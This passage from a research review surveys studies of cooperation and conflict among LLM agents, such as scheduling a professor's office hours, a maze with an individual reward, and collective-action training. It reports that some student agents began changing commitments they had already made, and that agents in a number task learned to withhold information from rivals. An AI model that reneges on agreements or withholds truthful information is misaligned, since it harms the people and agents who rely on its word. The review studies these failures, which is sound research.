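The clearest conflict of interest is in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, where students compete for individual meetings in a professor's few free hours. When agents kept a separate history for each conversation, the professor's agent typically gave hours to whoever asked first and didn't move earlier bookings to fit in more students. Putting all of an agent's conversations into one history didn't stop such failures, and some students' agents also began changing commitments they had already made. A single history did greatly improve the scheduling of group meetings when Opus organised them, because everyone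 needed the same answer.

The individual reward in the maze also creates a conflict, though Jha and colleagues describe the task as free of one. The run ends when any agent reaches the exit, and only that agent earns the reward, so a truthful report about an empty branch can help a rival win. The agents kept sending reports anyway. They had learned to send them from scripted demonstrations before this training, and the training changed little. Claiming a branch may also benefit the sender by keeping others out. The result suggests that a habit of sharing can persist despite some competition, but the agents in the number task, which had no such demonstrations, learned to stay silent.

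A shared reward doesn't reliably prepare agents for conflict either. When Zarov and colleagues tested their trained model on problems of collective action, cooperation didn't improve uniformly and depended on incentives and enforcement. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a shared objective removes the tension that makes cooperation difficult, and that researchers use settings with mixed interests to evaluate agents but rarely to train them. However, *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) cites work from 2025 that trained models to cooperate in text games such as Trust-and-Split, where an agent's own interest can conflict with the group's.
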